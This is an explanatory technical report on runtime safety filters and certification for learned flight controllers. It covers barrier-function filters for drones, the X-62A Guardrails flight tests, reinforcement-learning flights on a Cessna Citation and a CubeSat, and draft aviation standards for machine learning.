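When η is positive, the extra term keeps the system out of part of its safe set, and that part grows with the step length. Breeden and colleagues show that this margin is at most half as large as one based on how much the whole barrier condition could change during a step. In simulation, their conditions let a wheeled robot and a spacecraft finish tasks that an earlier, more cautious condition prevented. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) also uses a margin proportional to the step length and covers rules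 that involve both the state and the command.

### Drones with degraded satellite navigation

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two ways of protecting a trained network from bad position data. They tested both in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, with about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Each drone followed a fixed route, and every second its network lowered, held or raised the drone's speed, in steps of about 2.6 m/s. The drones cruised at 20 m/s and could fly at speeds from 7.5 to 36 m/s. Zongo and Wei counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 m of each other.

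The network had learned from accurate data. In the test, an adversary shifted the reported positions and speeds to hide danger, for example by making drones look farther apart. At full degradation, it could shift each position coordinate by 60 m and each speed by 2 m/s, but headings remained correct.

Both methods first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data, given an assumed level of degradation. At an assumed level of 0.7, this calculation could place two drones up to 84 m closer together along each axis than in the data. Action filtering then checked the network's command against a barrier condition in that situation. Observation filtering gave the network that situation as input and used the resulting command unchanged.

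Action filtering barely changed the number of near mid-air collisions. Observation filtering reduced the average from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. The table gives the results for an assumed level of 0.7.

| Actual degradation | Near mid-air collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
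| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With accurate data, observation filtering seems to have made the drones less safe. Near collisions rose from about 2 in 100 episodes to about 8 in 100, which could be chance. Zongo and Wei attribute the increase to excessive caution, and also expect slower flights. With an assumed degradation level of 0.1, the method gave little protection once the actual level reached 0.25, and with an assumed level of 1.0, it caused false alarms when the data were good.

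Another option is to train the network to handle bad data. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that approximates the most harmful error at each step. Zongo and Wei expect the two approaches to complement each other but have not tested them together.

### Why action filtering failed

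Zongo and Wei believe that action filtering disrupted what the network had learned. The network resolves a conflict through a series of speed changes, while the barrier checks only one second ahead and may override a command that is part of a good plan. Filtering the observation instead leaves the plan intact.

However, this cannot be the whole explanation. A filter that enforces a valid control invariant set keeps the drones apart even if the network's commands are random. The drones nearly collided with the filter active, so at least one of the filter's assumptions was false. The actual error may have exceeded the assumed one, or another drone may have changed speed, contrary to the filter's assumptions. The hand-made barrier may also have described a set that is not control invariant. Zongo and Wei still list a certifiable guarantee as an advantage of action filtering, but the guarantee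 evidently did not hold in their test.

Their barrier is

h = ‖r‖² − 100² + τ r·w,

where *r* is the relative position of two drones, *w* is their relative velocity, and τ is 5 seconds in the main test. The last term is negative when the drones are approaching each other. The filter requires *h* to keep at least 80% of its value from one second to the next.

Suppose two drones are approaching a crossing at right angles, each 137 m away and flying at 20 m/s. They are 194 m apart and *h* is slightly positive, so this state is in the barrier's safe set. Even at full acceleration, a drone needs about 5 seconds to reach the crossing. By then, the other has flown at least 61 m, even under full braking, and is within 76 m of the crossing. No series of speed commands can keep the drones at least 100 m apart, so the set is not control invariant.

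None of the three commands meets the filter's condition in this state, so the filter selects braking, which violates the condition least. Both drones brake equally, so they are still on course to reach the crossing at the same time.

Zongo and Wei report that the filter almost always found a permitted command, but this does not rule out this explanation, because their figure is a share of all decisions. If 65 drones each fly 10 km at 20 m/s, an episode contains over 30,000 decisions. Suppose both drones had no permitted command for the ten seconds before every near collision. At the average rate of near collisions without a filter, this would affect about 5 decisions per episode, too few to notice in the overall share.

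The tests with other values of τ are better evidence for Zongo and Wei's view. A larger τ makes the barrier more cautious. At 20 seconds, it excludes the crossing drones unless they are at least 413 m away, and at that distance braking does meet the condition. If the invalid set were the main problem, a larger τ should have helped, but performance got worse, and at 20 seconds it was worse than with no filter. However, a larger τ also magnifies the effect of speed errors on *h*, so these tests are not conclusive either.

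A better experiment would vary the barrier and the network separately. For two drones on fixed crossing routes, the state is just two distances and two speeds, so the researchers could compute the largest control invariant set on a grid. They could then run the same traffic with the hand-made barrier and with the computed set, testing each with the existing network and with one trained with that filter active. If the hand-made barrier caused the near collisions, the computed set should prevent most of them with the existing network. Training with the filter should help more than changing the set if the cause was the disruption of learned behaviour. The researchers should also record whether a permitted command existed in the seconds before each near collision.

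### An adaptive learner that works against its filter

A filter can also interfere with a controller that keeps adapting in flight. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) studies this on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. A conventional controller flies the aircraft, and a trained network continually updates estimates of how the aircraft differs from the model. The controller uses these estimates to correct its commands. A safety filter then limits bank and pitch to 30 degrees and limits the turning rates.

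The network learns about model errors by comparing the aircraft's motion with that of a reference model. Suppose the reference model predicts a roll acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, but the filter allows only 4. The network counts the shortfall of 6 as model error, so the controller commands more roll. The filter removes the increase, the shortfall remains, and the network's estimates of model error keep growing. In the simulation, they grew until they reached their programmed bounds. When the filter stops intervening, the controller may still act on these false estimates.

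Raguse and colleagues solved this with hedging, a technique that engineers originally developed for actuators at their limits. The reference model also receives the filter's correction, so it too predicts 4, and the network detects no shortfall. With hedging, the aircraft followed safe commands accurately and stayed within its limits when commands were unsafe.

The filter also needs a margin for model errors. A disturbance observer reduces this margin by estimating the current model error from the aircraft's motion, so the filter only has to allow for the part not yet estimated. After an initial period, the unestimated part is at most the model error's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's speed. If the model error changes by at most 1 rad/s² per second and the observer's speed is 10 per second, the unestimated part is at most 0.1 rad/s².

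The evidence comes from one simulated flight, in which the estimates grew without hedging. Raguse and colleagues describe the loss of stability only as a possibility.

### Observers with an error bound

Robust margins usually require a bound on the error in the state estimate. An observer is an algorithm that estimates the full state from partial measurements. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) trains an observer from data, together with a model of the system and a function *V* that measures how far apart two estimates are. For the observer to be reliable, *V* must shrink whenever two of its copies receive the same measurements. The paper enforces this during training with Min and Azizan's output-layer formula.

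Their theorem bounds the estimation error by the sum of four terms. The first comes from the initial error and dies out over time. The second is proportional to the largest measurement error, the third to the largest error in the recorded commands, and the fourth to the square root of the learning error. With the settings they used for one test, a measurement error of at most 1 can add about 3.2 to the error in the estimate. A filter designed for errors of that size would remain valid with this observer.

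However, the formula enforces the rule only on a pair of auxiliary networks, and the observer that runs is trained to imitate them. Any mismatch adds to the learning error. The theorem depends on the largest learning error over the whole region, but Bae and colleagues report only root-mean-square estimation errors. The theorem also requires bounded noise, and their test noise was Gaussian, which is unbounded.

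The observer was tested on a chaotic system of equations, a bicycle model and two connected models of nerve cells. On the bicycle model, the root-mean-square error after the first second was 0.014 without noise and 0.059 with it. None of the tests connected the observer to a safety filter, so they do not show how large a margin the filter would need or how much that margin would reduce performance.

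## Flight and hardware tests of runtime safety filters

Flight tests expose a safety filter to errors that its designer did not include in simulation. In September 2024, a filter based on control barrier functions flew on a modified F-16 while the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits it enforced. Learned controllers have flown on a business jet and a small satellite, but engineers used other safeguards for them.

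### Switching, optimising and blending

The simplest filter passes every command through until the system is about to leave its safe set, then switches to a backup controller. The established example is automatic ground collision avoidance. Singletary and colleagues describe how it monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, then rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot disoriented or unconscious, so it acts without waiting for the pilot to respond. The collision avoidance system on airliners only recommends a manoeuvre for the pilot to fly.

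Switching filters differ in what happens after the switch. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call a filter a recovery guardrail if it only prevents a particular danger, as ground collision avoidance does. They call it a reversionary guardrail if it hands control to a simpler controller that can also finish the mission.

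A switch takes all control away from the network, even when a small correction would be enough. The second design therefore changes the command as little as possible. Raguse and colleagues write it as a quadratic program,

minimise ½‖u − u_n‖² over all u in U, subject to every barrier condition,

where u_n is the network's command and U contains the commands the actuators can deliver. If there is only one barrier condition and the actuator limits play no role, the solution is the closed formula that HardNet-Aff uses in its output layer. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a filter can enforce many constraints together, while a switching filter usually handles one or a few and can be more cautious.

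Guardrails, the filter by Singletary and colleagues, mixes the two commands instead:

u = (1 − λ)u_n + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

Here u_b is the backup controller's command and β is a positive constant. The margin h_I comes from the backup-set method and is non-negative as long as the backup manoeuvre would still work. λ is close to 0 far inside the safe set, where the network is in control, and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the backup controller has full control.

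The table compares the designs for the sinking aircraft at 20 m/s when the network commands no pull-up. The quadratic program uses α = 1 per second, and the blend uses β = 0.1 per metre.

| Height above the floor | Margin | Switching | Quadratic program | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
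| 45 m | 5 m | 0 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, with a full pull-up command. At 50 commands a second, it has to act one step early because the aircraft sinks 0.4 m per step. The other two filters intervene earlier and more gently.

The blend keeps this aircraft safe because it satisfies a barrier condition. The backup command is a full pull-up, so the blended command is 5λ and the margin changes at the rate ḣ = −v(1 − λ). Since 1 − e^(−βh) is never more than βh, ḣ ≥ −βvh. This is the barrier condition with α = βv, which is 2 per second at 20 m/s. Singletary and colleagues use similar reasoning in a general theorem. At the boundary the filter issues the backup command, which keeps the system inside the set, and no restriction is necessary anywhere else. If each actuator has a minimum and a maximum,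 the blend also stays within those limits, because it is an average of two commands that are within them.

The disadvantage is that blending also changes commands that are already safe. If the network commands 4 m/s² at 50 m, the quadratic program leaves the command unchanged, but the blend raises it to 4.4 m/s². The effect can be worse when the aircraft could avoid a boundary by turning either way. If the pilot turns left and the backup manoeuvre turns right, an even mixture of the two flies straight on. The aircraft stays safe because the backup turn eventually takes over, but the pilot's left turn would also have worked.

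A filter may not have access to the final command. Hobbs and colleagues describe spacecraft in which the network chooses only waypoints and a separate system, perhaps from another supplier, handles the remaining control. The filter can then switch controllers or act as a command reference governor, which changes the controller's input. Observation filtering in the drone separation study also changed the controller's input. Such filters often intervene unnecessarily, and they cannot directly enforce limits on quantities such as torque.

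### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They flew fourteen scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, no controller based on barrier functions had flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

The pilot used the stick to command a pitch rate and a roll rate. Software converted the pitch rate to a load factor, Guardrails adjusted the load factor and the roll rate, and the aircraft's existing flight control system moved the control surfaces. The filter predicted the backup manoeuvre with a point-mass model of the aircraft that did not include wind or changes in airspeed.

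The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without bringing it closer to the altitude floor or ceiling. In a level turn with bank angle φ and speed V, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 200 m/s, a 60-degree bank gives a load of 2 g and a radius of 2.4 km. A 75-degree bank cuts the radius to 1.1 km but raises the load to 3.9 g. A steeper backup turn lets the aircraft fly closer to the boundary, as long as the load stays within the g-limit and the pilot can tolerate it.

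**Load factor.** The first test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails clamped the command to this range, without any blending. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g, the filtered command stayed within the limit, but the measured load factor exceeded it by a fraction of a g. This happened because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the simple lag in the model. A slightly lower command limit or a better actuator model would have prevented it. Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes, although in this one the aircraft itself exceeded the load factor limit.

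**Altitude.** The next test set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and later tried to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The weight λ remained below 1 throughout, which means h_I remained positive and, according to the filter's model, the backup manoeuvre was always available. When the pilot pitched down from the ceiling after about 100 seconds, λ quickly fell to zero, so the filter did not hinder the descent.

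While the pilot pushed against a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As it approached the limit, λ rose and the backup controller pushed the aircraft back. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's command took effect again. A more aggressive blending function would reduce the bouncing but take more control away from the pilot, and the researchers had prioritized the pilot's authority. They also considered the filter too cautious because it began to act relatively far from the floor.

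**Geofence.** In the third type of test, the aircraft flew straight at the boundary of a forbidden area. After about 25 seconds, the filtered commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's. Guardrails banked the aircraft and turned it parallel to the boundary. From about 35 to 60 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden area, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft hardly rolled.

Another test combined the geofence with the altitude floor. The pilot approached the geofence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would reach both limits at about the same time. Guardrails began to intervene after about 100 seconds. It banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which kept the aircraft clear of both limits. The pilot took over after about 140 seconds and ended the test.

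In the last tests, Guardrails enforced all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot descended from 22,000 feet towards the geofence, and Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. The pilot tried unsuccessfully for about 30 seconds to turn back towards the boundary, then turned away and regained control. Next the pilot banked 75 degrees the other way and flew at the boundary again with the nose down. The filter intervened a second time, just as the aircraft reached the floor. The pilot pulled up hard, and Guardrails allowed the pull-up but limited its command to 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed out of the forbidden area and above the floor, again with slight overshoots in the load factor.

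These limits can conflict because the aircraft has to meet them all with the same lift. At a bank of 75 degrees, a load of 4 g has a vertical component of only 1.04 g, which leaves 0.04 g to stop a descent. An aircraft that reaches the floor in such a turn must roll towards level to pull up effectively, and this widens the turn. A separate filter for each limit could miss this conflict. Guardrails uses the smallest of the margins along a single simulated manoeuvre, so the manoeuvre has to satisfy all the limits at once.

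The model's simplifications remain a weakness. The filter treats speed as fixed, but in some tests the aircraft slowed rapidly. A slower aircraft can turn more tightly at the same bank, but below a certain speed its wings cannot produce the load factor needed for a level turn. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow.

The proof may also not fully cover the backup turn, which goes left or right, whichever is shorter. When the aircraft faces the boundary squarely, as at the start of the geofence test, both turns are equally long, and a tiny change in heading can reverse the turn direction. The theorem assumes a backup controller without such jumps. The flown controller may have avoided the problem, for example by keeping its initial turn direction, but Singletary and colleagues don't give its exact design.

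Earlier tests used the same kind of filter on a quadrotor, with a backup controller that brakes to a stop. The quadrotor flew at over 100 km/h towards a virtual wall and stopped before reaching it.

### What these flights show about AI controllers

A human gave the commands in all fourteen F-16 scenarios and in the quadrotor tests. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI controllers, and the X-62A can fly under an AI pilot, but none of the flights they report used a neural controller.

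The theorem covers any controller whose command is Lipschitz continuous in the state and jumps only at isolated moments in time. A ReLU network that outputs a load factor and a roll rate meets this condition. A network that picks one manoeuvre from a list may not, because a tiny change in the state can change its choice. This is probably a minor problem here, since the filter multiplies any jump in the network's command by 1 − λ, which shrinks to zero at the boundary.

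Although no network flew the aircraft, the flights are useful evidence for AI controllers because the pilot was trying to defeat the filter. Few trained networks would keep steering toward a geofence for ten minutes. But a network can reverse its command at every control step, much faster than a pilot, who can reverse the stick only a few times a second. Rapid reversals would test the model's prediction of how the aircraft responds to a change in command, which was inaccurate in these flights. The filter would not have to leave a network feeling in control near the limit, as it does a pilot, so engineers could choose a more aggressive blend and probably get rid of most of the bouncing.

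### A controller that learned to fly a business jet

In November 2022 and August 2023, researchers at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology used a Cessna Citation II to test a controller that learns during flight. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe the tests in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*. Their controller is meant to help an aircraft recover after damage, when the designer's model is no longer accurate, so it started every trial with no model of the aircraft.

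The controller's task was to follow a changing pitch rate or roll rate. For the first 20 to 25 seconds of a trial, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a linear model to the aircraft's response. It then used reinforcement learning to estimate the future cost of its commands and chose commands that reduced this cost. The cost function is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx, with the matrix *P* learned in flight, so the controller uses reinforcement learning but not a neural network.

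Of 21 trials, 16 met the design specifications. All five failures occurred among the ten trials in which the controller learned first and then kept its parameters fixed. In two of the failures, the fitted model's parameters were inverted, and in one of those two the controller's commands were inverted as well. In the other three, the aircraft left level flight or its response oscillated. The controller learned continuously in the remaining eleven trials, which all met the specifications. These included trials with the landing gear down and with the flaps extended by 15 and 40 degrees, although the response oscillated slightly at 40 degrees. The pilots changed the configuration and stabilised the aircraft before each trial, and the controller then learned from scratch. The trials therefore show that the controller can learn to fly an aircraft in different configurations, but they do not test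 a sudden failure in mid-flight.

The published design had no runtime filter to protect the aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the same flights, describes the precautions. The controller commanded only one axis at a time and followed automatically generated targets that kept the aircraft within its assigned airspace. The researchers first tested the model-fitting alone in flight, then added the learning, and finally let the controller perform its task. Engineers on board watched the controller's behaviour on one laptop and could disengage it from another.

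A barrier filter would be difficult to add because it needs the model that this controller was designed to work without. After damage, a filter that uses a model of the intact aircraft could be as wrong as the barrier built for 5 m/s² was on the aircraft with ice. The filter could instead use the model that the controller fits in flight, but then an error in that model, such as an inverted parameter, would affect both the controller and the filter.

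Deep networks have reached flight through separate work. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) trained a network for the same Delft research aircraft, but tested it in simulation with ideal sensors and left flight tests for later. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field experiments on drones.

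### Pilots as the backup

When a learned controller flies an aircraft, the usual safeguard is a person who can switch it off. The F-16 that DARPA's AI agent flew in 2026 had a pilot with such a switch. NASA used a remote pilot in its Learn-to-Fly tests, in which an aircraft models its own aerodynamics and adapts its controller in flight. *L₁ Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports that the pilot could return the test aircraft at any time to a mode in which the stick moved the control surfaces directly. NASA deliberately made the aircraft unstable in some of these tests.

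This arrangement is a switching filter in which a person does the monitoring. A person can notice dangers that no one wrote into a barrier function, but needs time to react. If the pilot of the sinking aircraft takes one second to recognise the danger, the aircraft loses 20 m, half the height it needs for a full pull-up. Human monitoring therefore suits tests at high altitude better than flight close to the ground, which is why ground collision avoidance is automatic.

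### A neural network in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural controller on a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite with no pilot to take over. The test built on work from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme on trusted spacecraft autonomy. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to choose where the satellite should point, and a conventional attitude controller turned the satellite. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

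In the published test, the network kept the sensor pointed far enough from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement, because it had turned the satellite away as the Sun approached the target direction. This may not have been a mistake, since no direction satisfies both requirements when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target, and the network met the one that protected the sensor.

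A separate statistical model, called a watchdog, predicted the loss of pointing. It uses the activity inside the network to estimate how well the network will perform. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite missed the requirement. A watchdog cannot replace a safety filter because it does not change any commands, but its warning could prompt operators or another controller to prepare.

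The framework also includes a runtime filter, but Hobbs and colleagues leave its results to future work. Their flight data show that the trained network avoided pointing at the Sun in this test, but they don't show whether a filter would have stopped it from doing so.

Before launch, the researchers ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with attitude-control hardware. The processor tests showed that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that the pointing commands were calculated incorrectly. An output layer inside the network probably would not have caught either problem, since both arose after the network had produced its output.

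### Built-in constraints on hardware

None of these aircraft or satellites had an output layer that enforced hard constraints inside the network, and no real flight of such a layer appears to have been published. CAffNet-Lite, PS2-RL and Findeisen and colleagues' ellipsoid layer were flown only in simulation.

In the closest hardware test, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a learned controller in a laboratory on a non-linear system with one degree of freedom. The method uses a predictive controller's model to determine, before training, which pairs of state and command are safe. A filter then projects each of the network's commands onto this safe set, both in training and in use. The paper reports that the network explored safely and that its training converged to a stable policy.

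This filter works much like an output layer, since the network trains on the commands that reach the hardware. The test is good evidence that projection during training can work on a real machine. But calculating the safe pairs in advance is practical only because the system is so small. For the F-16 model, this calculation would face the same curse of dimensionality as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

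*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) restricts the learner to a finite list of conventional controllers, each of which provably keeps the quadcopter in the same safe set. Any sequence of choices is therefore safe, and no projection is needed. This makes the learner less flexible, because it can only issue commands that one of the listed controllers would produce. The example task is hovering.

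### What a few flights can establish about rare failures

Suppose that each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
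| 14 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Fourteen successes are therefore compatible with a filter that fails almost one time in five. This estimate may be too favourable, because the F-16 scenarios were not independent. They used the same aircraft and the same method within two weeks, and several took place on the same flight. If each of the five flights counts as one trial, the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%. If the small excesses in load factor count as failures, the calculation does not apply, because it assumes there were none.

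Engineers would need about three million flight hours without an accident to show, through flight tests alone, that a controller causes less than one accident per million hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to complete those hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about eight years.

A filter can make the task much easier, because an accident then requires two failures. Suppose a network issues a dangerous sequence of commands once per 1,000 hours. If the filter fails in up to 19% of such cases, there could be an accident about every 5,200 hours. Reducing the rate to one per million hours requires a filter that fails in at most one case in 1,000, and showing this takes about 3,000 successful interventions. A large test programme could collect that many, because a test pilot can provoke several in one flight.

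The calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to fail when the network does. A faulty sensor can break this assumption by feeding both bad data. The calculation also assumes that the interventions in the tests resemble those in service. A pilot can approach a geofence from many directions but cannot easily produce ice on the wings or a frozen speed reading. Engineers can inject such faults in ground tests with real hardware, which Hobbs and colleagues mention but have not yet done.

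Besides counting successes, flight tests can check the assumption behind a filter's proof that the model's errors stay below some bound. A computer can measure these errors throughout every flight, even when the filter has nothing to correct. At 50 measurements a second, ten minutes of flying gives 30,000 comparisons between the predicted and the actual motion. Neighbouring measurements are too similar to count as independent tests, but they can show an engineer that a margin is too small before anything dangerous happens. For example, the excess load factor on the X-62A, of only a fraction of a g, revealed an error in the actuator model.

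## What aviation standards and regulators ask of learned controllers

A regulator must accept the evidence that a neural controller is safe before a certified aircraft can carry it. The first aviation standard written for machine learning was still a draft in October 2026, and its first version will leave out reinforcement learning and the most safety-critical functions. An older standard, written mainly for drones, lets designers use an unproven network alongside trusted components that can override it. Regulators and researchers do not yet agree on how much assurance the network itself needs in such a design.

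### Why software assurance fits networks badly

Manufacturers assure airborne software mainly by controlling how they develop it. Under the main standard, DO-178C, engineers write requirements, trace the code to them, and test until they have exercised the code. The amount of work depends on the development assurance level. The Air Current, an aviation news service, explains that the levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety.

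Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why test coverage and requirements tracing work badly for a neural network. If a conventional program has a separate branch for flight below 500 feet and no test enters it, coverage stays below 100%. A network performs the same multiplications at every altitude, so a single test can reach 100%. An auditor can also trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it serves, but cannot find a requirement that explains why one weight is 0.37 rather than 0.38.

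The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its training data and learning process. Regulators therefore also want evidence about both, which EASA calls learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this includes the network's performance on independent data and a quantified bound on how well it generalises to new inputs. Such bounds usually apply to the average error, so they do not by themselves rule out a rare dangerous command.

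### The draft standard for machine learning

A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on a standard for learned systems since 2019. Its draft, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, treats the trained model and the processing of its data as one unit with its own requirements. Under the draft, engineers verify the data and the trained model, then check that the version for the aircraft's computer performs as well as the trained model. The existing software and hardware standards still apply to the implementation.

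In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first version covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, and the model must not change in service. It also covers nothing above level C, so a manufacturer cannot use it for a model that the safety assessment assigns to level A or B. A controller that could fly the sinking aircraft into the ground would probably be level A, whatever its training method.

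The table applies the restriction on training to controllers from earlier sections. The limit on the assurance level comes on top of it.

| Controller | What it learns from | Does the training method fit? |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu research networks | scores in a table | yes |
| Mini Wheelbot | commands of a predictive controller | yes |
| HardNet unicycle | the cost of simulated runs | probably not |
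| Drone racer, PS2-RL quadrotor, CubeSat network | rewards | no |
| Cessna Citation controller | its own flight, while flying | no |

An output layer does not change whether a controller's training is classified as supervised or reinforcement learning. CAffNet learned by imitation with its layer in place, which is still supervised learning, and PS2-RL still uses reinforcement learning with its layer.

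Reinforcement learning is harder than supervised learning to fit into a standard built around data. In supervised learning, an auditor can inspect a fixed set of examples and check the answers. During reinforcement learning, the network's own commands determine which states it visits, and no state comes with a correct answer, so the evidence would have to cover the reward function and the simulator. An engineer might record the trained network's commands and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them, but someone would still have to show that the recorded commands are correct.

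EUROCAE plans to publish a report by 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The committee intends to cover the technique in the standard's second version, but gave no date for that version in its presentation. Until it is published, a manufacturer whose controller was trained with reinforcement learning has to work out with the regulator what evidence is acceptable.

### Case-by-case approval and proposed rules

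The FAA already uses issue papers for new technology to record what evidence an applicant must provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is design assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The issue paper is a useful precedent for the kind of evidence the FAA will accept, but this network has far less control over the aircraft than one that moves the control surfaces.

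They also report that the FAA has doubts about the draft standard because it emphasises the development process over the finished product. The FAA wants evidence about the trained network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A proved limit on every output would also be evidence about the finished product, since it holds however engineers trained the network.

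*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research report from June 2026, assesses verification methods, run-time assurance and contingency management, drawing on work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and finds that safety assurance must advance significantly before AI systems can safely perform critical functions. It also calls for more research on real-time monitoring, so it treats runtime filters as an incomplete solution.

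Another FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), constructs a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The network only estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional autopilot steers the aircraft. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

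EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and that reinforcement learning will follow. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It also rules out learning during operation, so engineers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

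EASA's guidance is more advanced than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA can already approve individual applications under special conditions based on its concept papers, so this guidance may matter for reinforcement learning sooner than the joint standard. But they also report that EASA will at first accept only supervised learning, and no learned components at level A or B.

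### The practice for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269, approaches the problem from the other end. It allows a designer to use a "complex function" that has not gone through accepted assurance, and one of its appendices describes a machine-learning autopilot. Four kinds of trusted component surround the function:

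- an input manager, which checks the sensor data;
- a safety monitor, which detects misbehaviour;
- one or more recovery functions, which return the aircraft to a safe state or keep it there;
- a switch, which passes on the commands of either the complex function or a recovery function.

The safety assessment determines the assurance level of these components. Crossing any of the aircraft's predefined bounds counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, whatever the network did, so the monitor has to act at an earlier threshold. For the aircraft sinking at 20 m/s, the bound is the floor, and with a total delay of half a second the threshold must be at least 50 m above it.

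ASTM developed the practice for drones but says it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. One stated benefit is that designers can change the complex function after certification with less repeated work, which would suit a network that engineers retrain often.

The ASTM practice fits switching filters better than filters that correct commands. It requires that the output always come from exactly one selected function, as the NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) notes. A quadratic-program filter or the Guardrails blend can issue a command that neither the network nor the backup controller produced. A designer could perhaps present the whole filter as the recovery function, with the network's command as one of its inputs. But ASTM does not let trusted components rely directly on unassured data, so the designer would have to show that the result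 is safe for anything the network might send. HardNet-Aff's theorem covers every finite command. If the network outputs an infinite or undefined number, its formula can return an undefined one, so the code has to catch such values first.

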